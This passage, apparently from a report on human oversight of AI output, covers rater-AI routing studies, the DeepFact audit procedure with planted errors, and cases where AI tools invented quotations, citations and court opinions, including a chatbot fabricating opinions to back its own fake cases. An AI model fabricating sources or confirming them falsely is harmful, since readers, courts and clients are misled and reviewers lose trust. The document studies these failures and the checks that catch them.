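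Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels and considered them very accurate, but they give no error rate. Seo and colleagues judged about 16% of the labels in their collection, which came from different material, to be wrong or ambiguous. Some label errors would favor the checker, so if 5% of the labels were wrong, that would not necessarily cancel the gain.

The results also make it hard to tell how well this kind of review would protect a reader from errors. After the best routing, about 167 of the 1,918 verdicts were still wrong, but the researchers do not say how many were missed errors and how many were false alarms. They do not report the share of sentences that were false either, so it is impossible to calculate what share of the false sentences were caught or to compare the raters with someone who approved everything.

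The human raters were crowd workers who spent a few minutes on each sentence. Bridgers ranked expert fact-checkers above the AI checker, so sending sentences to them would presumably have helped more, at a higher price per hour. The checker ran on a model from 2024. A current model would make fewer mistakes, and people might beat it on far fewer than 280 sentences, or on different ones.

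## A 2026 test of assisted raters on eight datasets

DeepMind's gain came from one task and one AI fact-checker. Rishub Jain, one of the lead researchers on that project, later directed a larger test of whether the approach works elsewhere. Shi and colleagues, who published the test in October 2026, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions. Three people answered each question without help, three with one kind of AI assistance and three with another.

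### The questions, the raters and the models

Two of the eight datasets test factual knowledge, with 1,527 questions between them. The smaller one has 300 questions from FACTS Search, which Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues designed for models that can search the web (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025). One question asks for the Danish director born 24 years after a Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a Danish film producer, without naming either of them.

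The larger one has 1,227 questions about everyday customs in 45 countries and regions, taken from *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). One asks what Singaporeans use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). The rater marks each of four possible answers true or false and gets credit only if all four marks are right, so random guessing succeeds 6.25% of the time. Chiu and colleagues had five people from the region verify each question, and report human accuracy of 92.4%. In the 2026 test, the most common answer among three unassisted raters was right only 71.0% of the time, probably because many raters were answering about places they did not know.

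The other six datasets cover deception, unsafe actions by household robots, bias, reasoning puzzles and people's preferences between two chatbot replies. The researchers looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70% in screening, because people have little to correct when a model is nearly perfect. This makes the error rates higher than they would be on ordinary questions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered every question five times, and the most common answer counted. On the two factual datasets, both could search the web. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026.

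### What a perfect router could reach

Routing can only help where one side is right and the other is wrong. Let H be 1 if the raters' most common answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let A be the same for the model. Shi and colleagues define two shares of the questions:

opportunity: Ω = P(H = 1, A = 0)

risk: R = P(H = 0, A = 1)

The opportunity is the share of questions on which people are right and the model is wrong, so using the human answer corrects an error. The risk is the share on which using the human answer would replace a correct model answer with a wrong one. The table compares unassisted people with Sonnet on all 3,957 questions.

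| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect router would give the right answer whenever either side had it:

P(A = 1) + Ω = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Adding 15.5 points to the people's score of 62.5% gives the same result, 78.0%. Using the human answer every time would gain 12.7 points but lose 15.5, so accuracy would be 2.8 points lower than Sonnet's. A real router beats Sonnet only if it sends people more questions from the 12.7% than from the 15.5%.

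People and Sonnet often failed on the same questions. Both were wrong on 22.0% of the questions, compared with the 13.0% (37.5% × 34.7%) expected if their errors had been unrelated. People were still a better second opinion than Gemini. On the questions reserved for testing, a perfect router, which picks the correct answer whenever either source gives it, could reach 79.1% accuracy with Sonnet and people and 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini, although Gemini alone was slightly more accurate than people.

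### A list of candidates or a set of steps

For the first kind of assistance, Sonnet wrote its three most likely answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence so that raters would be less likely to defer to its top answer.

For the second kind, Gemini split the question into steps and answered each step several times. Where its answers mostly agreed, the rater saw the answer filled in and could edit it. The rater answered the remaining steps, and Gemini then either split the unresolved ones further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review. This was meant to have people do the steps where Gemini's answers were inconsistent. On CulturalBench, however, Gemini filled in 96% of the steps and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

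To see where assistance helped, Shi and colleagues calculated human accuracy separately for questions the model got wrong and questions it got right:

q₀ = P(H = 1 | A = 0)

q₁ = P(H = 1 | A = 1)

| Help | Model used for comparison | All questions | Model wrong (q₀) | Model right (q₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | about 76% |
| Three candidates | Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | about 84% |
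| None | Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | about 78% |
| Partly completed steps | Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | about 89% |

The figures in the last column follow from the others. With the candidate list, overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors. They were right on about one in five of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with more than one in three without the list.

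Seeing the steps made people two percentage points more accurate overall but less useful to a router. A perfect router between Gemini and unassisted people would be 76.6% accurate, but only about 71% accurate if the people had seen the steps. For Sonnet and the candidate list, the maximum accuracy falls from 78.0% to about 72%.

Hiding Sonnet's ranking did not stop raters from following it. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in one of the deception datasets and 16% of the time in the dataset of chatbot replies. Sonnet may have argued better for its top-ranked answer, which would have revealed the ranking.

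### Guesses from memory

The candidate list lowered accuracy most on the FACTS questions, by 26.3 points. On the other seven datasets together, accuracy rose by about 1.3 points.

Sonnet could search the web when the researchers measured its own accuracy, but not when it wrote the candidate answers. The raters therefore saw guesses from memory at questions that call for a search. On the FACTS tests, an earlier version, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, got 74.5% of the search questions right with a search tool, but only 29.0% of a separate set of factual questions right from memory. This suggests that search access matters a lot.

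On the 240 FACTS questions reserved for testing, raters scored 80.4% without help and 53.3% with the list, a loss of 27 points. Raters without help were right and Sonnet with search was wrong on only 10% of the questions, so at least 17 points of the loss must come from questions that Sonnet answered correctly with search. Raters who scored 80% without help had almost certainly looked things up, perhaps with another AI tool, though the researchers do not know how they used the internet. Many of them presumably skipped the search when they had the list.

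The missing search tool does not explain the pooled result. Sonnet with search got so few FACTS questions wrong that those questions can account for only about two points of the 16-point drop in q₀.

The steps did less harm on FACTS, where they lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 76.7%, but they could still mislead raters. On the question about the Danish director, Gemini's final answer was Nicolas Winding Refn, which matched the reference label. The three assisted raters did not see that answer. They saw steps that started from different facts, such as the birth of the producer Ole Palsbo in 1909, and each rater named a different wrong director. One of the three unassisted raters found Refn, after almost ten minutes. The researchers picked this case from those in which assistance changed the answers most, so it is not typical. The question names neither the singer nor the producer, so another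 director might also fit, in which case the label is too strict.

### Separate studies and two data errors

Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between assisted and unassisted raters are observational. They ran the three conditions in separate studies on Prolific in July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. For the FACTS questions, 44 people worked without help and 30 with the candidate list. If those 30 were less skilled or less careful, the list did not cause all of the loss. Such a gap in skill or care is unlikely to explain a 26-point loss, but it could easily explain the differences of one or two points in overall accuracy.

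The researchers also found two errors in their data that had distorted the results. Ratings from before they built their platform had no label for the type of help, so the software counted them as unassisted. This gave the unassisted group about seven votes per FACTS question, compared with about three for the assisted groups. More votes usually produce a more accurate result, so assistance looked worse than it was.

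On CulturalBench, the software discarded answers in an unexpected format, such as "1. TRUE" instead of "1: TRUE". It discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers but only 0.08% of those from people who worked through the steps, because their screen constrained the format. This difference produced most of the steps' apparent benefit on that dataset. The researchers corrected both errors before calculating the published figures. They have not released the ratings, which limits how far others can check the figures.

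### Routing on questions reserved for testing

The researchers tested three routing rules. The first uses whichever answer has the higher confidence score. The second uses the human answer when the model's confidence is below a threshold. The third uses both confidence scores to estimate how likely the human and the model each are to be right. The researchers fitted the rules on one part of the data and measured accuracy on the remaining 3,163 questions, which included all of CulturalBench.

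Combining the datasets, the pairings of people and models, and several ways of measuring and adjusting confidence gave 260 set-ups. For each one, the researchers reported the rule that did best on the test questions, a choice that favors routing. Even so, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, people or model. This standard is demanding because it assumes a company knows in advance which source is better for each kind of question.

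The next table shows one simple version that needs no fitting. It compares agreement among the three raters with agreement among the model's five answers, and uses the answer from whichever set has more agreement.

| Source of the answer | FACTS | CulturalBench | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no help | 80.4% | 71.0% | 64.6% |
| Sonnet | 81.2% | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini | 89.2% | 67.0% | 64.9% |
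| Routing: Sonnet and people, no help | 85.8% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
| Routing: Sonnet and people with candidates | 79.6% | 74.2% | 67.4% |
| Routing: Gemini and people, no help | 89.6% | 70.0% | 65.7% |
| Routing: Gemini and people with steps | 87.9% | 70.2% | 66.2% |
| Perfect router: Sonnet and people, no help | 91.2% | 83.7% | 79.1% |

Routing between Sonnet and unassisted people helped on the factual questions. On FACTS it gained 4.6 points over Sonnet alone, nearly half of what a perfect router would gain. But Gemini alone was still more accurate, so a company using Sonnet would have gained more by switching to Gemini than by hiring three people per question. When the people had seen the candidate list, routing did slightly worse than Sonnet alone. On CulturalBench, routing improved on Gemini but did worse than people alone.

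Across all eight datasets, routing with Sonnet gained less than one of the 12 points available, mainly because the confidence scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones well. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure is about 68% for Gemini's confidence and 64% for agreement among raters. With signals this weak, the fitted rules sometimes stopped using people almost entirely. With Gemini and unassisted people, the threshold rule used the human answer on only 54 of the 3,163 questions. The rule that estimates both sides' chances of being right never used it, so it missed all 418 questions on which people could have corrected Gemini.

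People are also not always more accurate than a model when its answers are inconsistent. When at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people corrected it on 33 CulturalBench questions and were wrong on 17 that it got right. On the reasoning puzzles, they made 11 corrections and 17 new errors.

The content of an answer can be a better guide than confidence to when the human answer should be used. Where Sonnet marked more than one CulturalBench option as true, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 96 questions, and the reverse happened on only 23. Using the human answer in these cases would have added 73 correct answers, or about six points, compared with the 1.5 points gained from agreement. However, this pattern comes from the same questions that would be used to test it. It may also reflect the dataset more than knowledge of customs, since 93% of the questions have exactly one true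 option. Telling Sonnet this might produce much the same gain without raters.

The researchers also had a model, GPT-5.4-mini, read each question and assign it to people or AI. Its instructions drew on patterns found earlier by Xu and colleagues, such as that people do well on facts that are easy to look up. The model sent 98% of the FACTS questions to people, even though the AI in this comparison did slightly better on them. On CulturalBench, assigning questions this way was 6.9 points less accurate than using the AI alone.

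### Why DeepMind's result was better

The tasks explain much of the difference. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports a routing gain of 1.6 points on factual sentences, and Sonnet with unassisted people gained about as much on CulturalBench and more on FACTS. The results were weaker on deception and unsafe actions, where the models often gave the same wrong answer every time. On those datasets, the agreement rule and GPT-5.4-mini's choices both missed about 59% of the corrections that people could have supplied, compared with 3% to 4% on the other five. DeepMind also had a finer measure of confidence, based on up to 50 attempts per sentence instead of five.

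Testing a threshold on different questions from those used to choose it probably matters less for factual material. DeepMind used the same sentences for both, but Shi and colleagues fitted their threshold on other questions and still gained 3.8 points on FACTS with Sonnet. The gain from comparing agreement cannot come from a well-chosen threshold, because that rule doesn't use one.

The forms of assistance differed more. DeepMind's most successful display gave raters quotations from web pages and no verdict. Both kinds of help in the 2026 test supplied answers without quotations, which made them more like the DeepMind displays that misled raters.

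Xu and colleagues had already tried similar assistance on 122 questions their model was unsure about. Showing its two most likely answers raised individual raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points where the model was right, but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. They also split questions into steps, and on FACTS the model left nearly half of the steps to people. Accuracy on FACTS rose by ten points, but with 20 questions that is only two more correct answers. Leaving people more of the work may preserve their independent judgment, though 20 questions are too few to be sure.

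Shi and colleagues propose testing displays that contain only evidence, and asking raters for their own answer before they see any advice. They want these tests to include questions the model answers confidently but wrongly, because a router that relies on the model's confidence may never send them to people.

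## Specialists who check long research reports

Most of the questions given to crowd raters in the tests above had short answers. Research agents, such as the Deep Research products from OpenAI and Google, search the web and write reports of many pages with citations, which people may use in place of a literature review. Specialists in the subject should be the best people to check such reports, and a 2026 experiment measured how well they do it.

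### Why a report is harder to check than an answer

Yukun Huang and colleagues, some of them at Amazon, started their work on *DeepFact* by trying to check some reports themselves. A report could contain hundreds of checkable statements, and one difficult statement could take hours. By comparison, Niwa and colleagues had three annotators check claims from a model's answers to questions, and gave them up to ten candidate web pages for a claim. Each annotator spent about three minutes per claim.

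A sentence in a research report may combine several sources or make a comparison that none of them makes, according to Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*. For example, a report on construction scheduling called reinforcement learning the most promising approach for unpredictable conditions. To check this, a specialist had to read recent surveys of the field. The surveys praised the approach but did not establish that it was better than the alternatives, so the specialist marked the claim "inconclusive".

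Citations make checking easier only if they lead to the evidence. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10–20% of the claims in AI-written investment reports could not be verified from their citations. One report said that the UK's competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as November 3. Another report gave the correct price for a company takeover but linked to a page that had never existed. A reader may not suspect such errors when the rest of the report is good. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a report can score well overall while individual citations remain unverifiable.

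Experts often disagree even when they have the right source. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, had two experts compare statements from AI-written medical conclusions with a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of the studies on a medical question. The experts chose the same label (supported, contradicted or not supported) for 69% of the statements, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.52. An AI judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

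Adding a second reviewer may not help much, because expertise is narrow. In the DeepFact team's early trials, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on retrieval-augmented generation, although both topics concern language models. Second reviewers from a slightly different field often deferred to the first reviewer, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Reviewers also paid less attention as a session went on. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) also found that annotators' expertise affects how accurately they evaluate research answers.

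Reviewers also need a rule for claims that the evidence does not settle. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) tell raters to mark a claim true unless evidence clearly contradicts it. DeepFact counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported". The sentence about construction scheduling would therefore pass under the NewsBench rule but fail under DeepFact's.

### Five specialists working alone

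The DeepFact team recruited doctoral students who had published as first authors and reviewed papers in their field. In early trials, more senior researchers had often paid less attention to details. Each specialist wrote six questions on narrow topics they knew well, and three AI systems answered them with reports. The specialist then chose the three reports, one from each system, that they felt most confident checking. The main test covers 15 reports from five fields, including public health and control theory, which implies that there were only five specialists.

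The researchers selected 621 claims from these reports, favoring those that were central to a report's argument or that a program had flagged as doubtful. To measure the specialists' accuracy, they included hidden test claims with known answers. They planned for these to make up a quarter of the items, with four unsupported claims for every supported one. The final set has 143 test claims (23%), of which 120 contain a planted error.

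The researchers planted errors by altering sentences from the reports, for example in these ways:

- They swapped the names of two papers on antibiotic resistance, so that each finding was credited to the wrong one.
- They changed the frequency of certain resistance genes in soil from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300.
- They turned persistence from one of several factors behind language learners' listening scores into the main factor.

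The specialists were confident in their verdicts, and their pay depended on passing a check based on the hidden claims, but they judged only 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Marking every hidden claim "unsupported" would have scored at least 84%, though the specialists had no reason to do that because most of the other claims were supported. They caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 planted errors (53% to 73%), depending on how many of the 23 hidden claims without a planted error they judged correctly. That is higher than the third of errors that physicians caught in drafted messages, and close to the 62.5% of critical errors that unaided Dutch translators fixed.

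### How an audit changes a label

The researchers then had the specialists reconsider their labels in a procedure called "audit-then-score". Suppose a specialist has marked the altered sentence, with its figure of one resistance gene per 300 cells, as supported because a cited study found such genes in farm soil. An AI verifier reads the sentence and the surrounding report, searches the literature and finds that the usual figure is at most about one per 1,000. Because its verdict differs from the specialist's label, the verifier submits its evidence with a written explanation.

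The specialist compares the verifier's explanation with the reason for the original label and decides which is more convincing. If the specialist accepts the challenge, the label changes to "unsupported". Otherwise it stays the same. The researchers score the verifier only after this decision, so they don't penalize it for disagreeing with a label that the specialist has withdrawn. A better verifier can challenge the revised label in the next round.

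The specialists went through three such rounds. The first verifier was SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent running on GPT-4.1. The second was DeepFact-Eval, which the researchers had built for this task, also on GPT-4.1, and the third was DeepFact-Eval on the stronger GPT-5. The specialists did not know how good each verifier was, and the researchers told them that both the verifier's verdicts and the specialists' own could be wrong.

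| Round | Claims needing specialist work | Share of specialists' time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% | about 86% |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Accuracy rose by 30 percentage points over the four rounds, and the three audits together took about half as long as the first round. Amazon Science attributes the gain to auditing being an easier task, because an auditor can concentrate on comparing two cases, while a specialist starting from scratch has to find the evidence and interpret it.

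### How much the specialists contributed

Specialists could also have raised their scores by copying a verifier that was more accurate than they were. The first audit's results allow a test of this. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Hidden claims | Specialists right before audit | Specialists right after audit |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier right (104) | 64 (62%) | 96 (92%) |
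| Verifier wrong (39) | 23 (59%) | 19 (49%) |
| All (143) | 87 (60.8%) | 115 (80.4%) |

The verifier alone was right on 104 of the 143 claims, or 72.7%, and specialists who accepted every challenge would have scored the same. The specialists accepted 32 of the 40 correct challenges and only four of the 23 wrong ones, so their own judgment added 11 correct labels.

The specialists gained 31 points when the verifier was right and lost ten when it was wrong. DeepMind's crowd raters, who saw an AI fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, did worse, losing about as much when the checker was wrong as they gained when it was right. The specialists may have done better because they knew the subject, or because they recorded their own verdict before seeing the verifier's, as Shi and colleagues suggest raters should do. No group of specialists saw the verifier's case first, so the experiment doesn't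 show how much each factor contributed.

Also, no group rechecked its claims without a verifier, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look or from familiarity with the reports. However, the specialists rejected most of the wrong challenges, so they were not just deferring to the verifier.

How much the specialists contributed by the last round is less clear. The GPT-5 version of DeepFact-Eval agreed with the final labels on 87.2% of all 621 claims. If it was about as accurate on the hidden claims, the specialists' 90.9% accuracy was only slightly better than they would have achieved by accepting all of its verdicts. Five specialists are also a very small sample, however many claims they judged.

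### Errors that nobody disputes

An audit reopens a label only when the verifier disagrees with it, so a label stays wrong if the specialist and the verifier make the same mistake. In the first audit, both were wrong on 16 of the hidden claims, and the specialists corrected none of these. About 15 shared errors would be expected if their errors were unrelated, so the verifier's errors on these claims were nearly independent of the specialists'. In Shi and colleagues' test, by contrast, people and the model were wrong together much more often than expected by chance.

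A stronger verifier can still expose a shared error later. After the third audit, the specialists were wrong on only 13 hidden claims, so they must have corrected at least three of the 16. But nobody could have counted the shared errors without already knowing the correct answers. Among the ordinary claims, a mistake shared by the specialist and all three verifiers would look like a well-tested label.

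One claim from a report on evaluating long texts shows how such a mistake could arise. The report said that some researchers propose training dedicated models to grade long texts. DeepFact-Eval marked the claim as supported because the cited paper described earlier work this way. A human annotator found that the earlier work had used existing language models as judges, and marked the claim as contradicted. If the annotator had also relied on the cited paper's description, there would have been no dispute.

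About a month after the audits, the specialists reviewed the ordinary claims again, and 92.7% of their verdicts matched their earlier ones. This shows that their judgments were stable, but not necessarily correct, because the specialists could see all the verifiers' verdicts and explanations during the review.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

The 90.9% applies only to the hidden claims, most of which contained planted errors. The researchers based the planted errors on the kinds of mistakes they had seen in real reports, such as crediting a finding to the wrong paper, distorting a number or dropping a qualification. Some natural errors are very similar, such as the wrong closing date for the Amazon investigation, which a reviewer could find just by opening the cited page.

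Other natural errors are harder to imitate. One report said that the 2024 PILLAR trial had found that 75% of American participants preferred an injected HIV drug to daily pills. To reject this claim, a specialist had to find out that the trial was due to run until December 2025 and that the cited press release did not mention this result. Other studies had found similar preferences, so a search for the figure alone might have seemed to confirm the claim.

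Researchers also have to be sure of the answers to known-answer claims, which tends to exclude claims that the literature is divided on or that take hours to settle. An auditor may do worse on the excluded claims, because both sides can present respectable evidence. The gain from auditing may therefore be smaller on natural claims, though it could also be larger if specialists find natural errors even harder to spot without help.

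Twenty-seven percent of the test claims without planted errors were unsupported. The researchers had deliberately chosen more of the claims that a program had flagged as doubtful, so this figure is not the error rate of the reports.

### AI auditors in the specialists' place

The researchers also tested whether a program could take the specialists' role. Each of the three verifiers first judged the hidden claims alone, then audited another verifier by settling the cases where their verdicts differed. In every pairing, the result was more accurate than the audited verifier alone. When the two versions of DeepFact-Eval audited each other, the result was better than either version alone.

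A weak verifier auditing a strong one did about as well as a strong one auditing a weak one. The researchers conclude that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's judgment does. But both audits compared the same two sets of verdicts and explanations, so similar results are not very surprising. Model verifiers may also share mistakes that a specialist would notice, particularly if they run on the same underlying model.

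Requiring a specialist and an AI auditor to agree before changing a label had little effect. It raised accuracy from 86% to 88% after the second audit but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% after the third, a difference of one claim. The researchers plan to rely mainly on AI auditors for future updates and to bring specialists back for another check when more than 5% of the labels have changed.

Specialists could also save time by auditing only some of the disputes. The researchers used the recorded decisions to calculate how accurate the answers would have been if specialists had examined a random half of the disputes in each round. Accuracy would have reached 85.3% after three audits, compared with 90.9% if they had examined every dispute. With a quarter of the disputes, it would have reached 76.2%.

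### What the verifier catches and what it costs

For each claim, DeepFact-Eval reads the surrounding report, plans its searches, summarizes the documents it finds and searches again if important details are missing. The next table compares it with SAFE and with GPT-Researcher, a research agent that the DeepFact team adapted for checking. Every row except the last uses GPT-4.1. The catch rates and false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

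| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | False alarms | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | about 80% | 59% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | about 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | about 56% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims at a time | 77.9% | about 62% | 12% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | about 76% | 12% | $1.16 |
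| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | about 80% | 8% | not given |

About 61% of the claims were supported, so a program that approved everything would have been more accurate than SAFE. SAFE caught as many unsupported claims as the best verifier but also rejected more than half of the supported ones. Its search snippets seldom contain enough evidence for a sentence that draws on a whole paper. The researchers also counted a sentence as unsupported if SAFE rejected any claim in it. GPT-Researcher approved nearly everything because it accepted sources that were merely on the right topic.

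The researchers say that checking claims in groups greatly reduces the cost with only a minor loss of accuracy. But a reader who wants protection from errors loses more than the accuracy figures show, because checking ten claims at a time lowers the share of unsupported claims caught from about 76% to 56%. Checking a 300-claim report this way would cost $63 instead of $348.

Specialists cost far more. Building the full set of 944 claims, including 323 that the team's own annotators checked, took more than 400 hours, or at least 25 minutes per claim over all rounds. At the outside specialists' average pay of $30 an hour, that is about $13 per claim, so a report with 300 claims would take about 127 hours and cost about $3,800. A reviewer could instead examine only the claims that matter most and those the verifier rejects, as the researchers did when they chose their sample.

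The comparison between checkers also favors DeepFact-Eval, because both of its versions were used to revise the labels. When a specialist accepted one of its challenges, the revised label matched its verdict. SAFE and GPT-Researcher were not used this way. Their scores might have risen if specialists had examined their disagreements too, but this alone is unlikely to explain the large gaps in the table.

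### Disputes over older benchmarks

The DeepFact team also ran its verifier on three older human-labeled test sets and examined cases where the verifier and the label disagreed.

The largest share of disagreements came from ExpertQA, a collection of model answers to questions written by experts. The researchers took 100 sentences that its annotators had labeled definitely correct and 100 that they had labeled definitely incorrect. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of the labels. The researchers set aside 14 sentences that did not state checkable facts, such as advice to narrow a question, and had experts judge a random 30 of the remaining 76. The experts, who saw neither the original label nor DeepFact-Eval's verdict, agreed with DeepFact-Eval in 28 cases and with the original label in two.

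If the same proportion held for all 76, about 71 of the 200 labels would be wrong. One sentence labeled correct said that an in-memory database saves nothing to disk, but many such databases do save data to disk. The result is strong evidence against the disputed labels, but the experts could use language models in their research, so they may have picked up some of the same mistakes as the verifier. The sample also contained equal numbers of "correct" and "incorrect" sentences, so it does not give the error rate for ExpertQA as a whole.

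The evidence from SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts of papers, is more mixed. The verifier disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the researchers found that the abstract did not justify the label. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labeled as supported. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants, but a rare mutation was more frequent among patients. According to other research, the gene is a known risk factor.

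Experts then compared the verifier's evidence with the label's in the other 17 cases, without knowing which was which. They favored the verifier in four cases and the label in six, and could not decide the other seven. The researchers nevertheless estimate the verifier's true accuracy at 94.7%, up from 84.6%. They counted the verifier as right in all 12 cases with mismatched labels and assumed it was right in 40% of the other 17. The estimate is probably too high, because a label may be correct even if its abstract does not justify it.

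For the third set, Factcheck-Bench, the researchers judged the disagreements themselves and attributed 32 of 36 to wrong labels or overly vague claims. In one, the claim that computing with an abacus does not need much energy was labelled false. Another concerned whether China's Olympic success since the 1980s had been "remarkable", which evidence cannot settle.

These checks covered only the disputed labels, as did Seo and colleagues' review of other test sets. The corrected scores therefore credit the verifier for label errors it exposed, but do not penalize it for labels that both it and the original annotators got wrong.

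## Books, reports and court filings, and the rules that make a reviewer responsible

The researchers who tested specialists on research reports planted the errors themselves, so they could count how many the specialists missed. When a reviewer misses an error in a book or court filing, the failure becomes known only if someone finds the error after publication or filing.

### Quotations that survived five rounds of editing

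In May 2026, Steven Rosenbaum, who runs a media nonprofit in New York, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about what AI does to truth. He had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and disclosed this in the acknowledgments. Rosenbaum recounts in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026) that editors and proofreaders questioned the text and challenged citations over 15 months, in five rounds with more than 4,000 tracked changes. The book still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up.

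Ben Mullin, a reporter at The New York Times, asked Rosenbaum about the first of them five days after publication. The newspaper then asked people about quotations attributed to them, according to its article *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. Their replies show several kinds of error, which call for slightly different checks.

| Person quoted | What was wrong | Check that would have found it |
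|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, journalist | She never said it | Asking for the source, or asking Swisher |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two quotations do not appear in the book they cite | Searching the text of that book |
| Meredith Broussard, professor | She said it in a radio interview, not in the book cited | Searching the text of that book |
| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | Only the first half is genuine | Comparing the whole quotation with its source |

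A quick web search might have seemed to confirm the last two, because some or all of the words are real. But none of the checks requires expertise, and most take a few minutes. At ten minutes each, checking the book's more than 400 citations would have taken about 67 hours, which is not much in 15 months of editing.

Rosenbaum says the editing caught obvious errors, such as dead links and quotations with no source, but missed some that read well. He also says that the AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, an editor could have checked a quotation correctly in an early round and still printed a false one, so quotations have to be compared with their sources after all other editing is done. The 4,000 tracked changes, like edit distance in translation, are not evidence that anyone made that comparison.

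Rosenbaum's first count of errors was also too low. He spoke of "a handful", but the Times had found more than half a dozen in the sections it reviewed. For the new edition, he texted Swisher to confirm her corrected quotation.

### Consultants' reports

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government on the system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Neither Deloitte nor the department that published the report caught its errors. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited works that did not exist and quoted words that a judge had never written. One of the invented works was a book credited to a colleague whose research he knew. Someone unfamiliar with that research could have found the same error by searching a library catalog, and the false quotation by searching the judgment.

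Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and repaid the last installment of the A$440,000 contract. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay written by Claude, puts the repayment at A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract price. Such a refund gives a firm a reason to check references, but it is small compared with the harm if a government acts on a false account of the law.

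KPMG, another consulting firm, had a similar problem in June 2026 with a report on AI. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*, connects the case with a warning from GPTZero that invented citations are becoming more common. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI text, so it benefits from such warnings. If the false material in KPMG's report was mainly citations, a reviewer could have found it by looking each one up.

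### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier rulings, and a language model can invent a ruling as easily as it can invent a book. Invented rulings are more likely to be discovered, because the opposing lawyers have good reason to look for them.

The problem became widely known in 2023 through *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the plaintiff's lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers at first defended them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had not promptly corrected the error. A reviewer should not ask the model that supplied a citation to confirm it, because the model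 can also invent the source.

On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which one of the briefs cited two invented cases. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough. She could not explain how they got into the brief, and said that no generative AI had written that part of it. The court did not determine where the cases came from. It told lawyers that they must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel, who investigates misconduct.

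The court also struck the two citations and the arguments attached to them from the brief, so the penalty fell partly on the party she represented. Looking up the citations would have prevented this, wherever they came from.

Sometimes the person who made the error receives a fairly light penalty. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI, but still granted part of his motion. A New York judge, Linda Kevins, pointed out that such mistakes also harm others. The opposing party and the court lose time and money, and an invented opinion can damage the reputation of the judge named as its author.

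A lawyer may also use a model without meaning to. In November 2026, two High Court judges in England called a senior prosecutor's explanation for citing a nonexistent case "unsatisfactory". The Guardian, as quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the reference came from an AI answer in an internet search. A rule that only required lawyers to check chatbot text might not have prompted her to check the reference.

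### Which check finds which legal error

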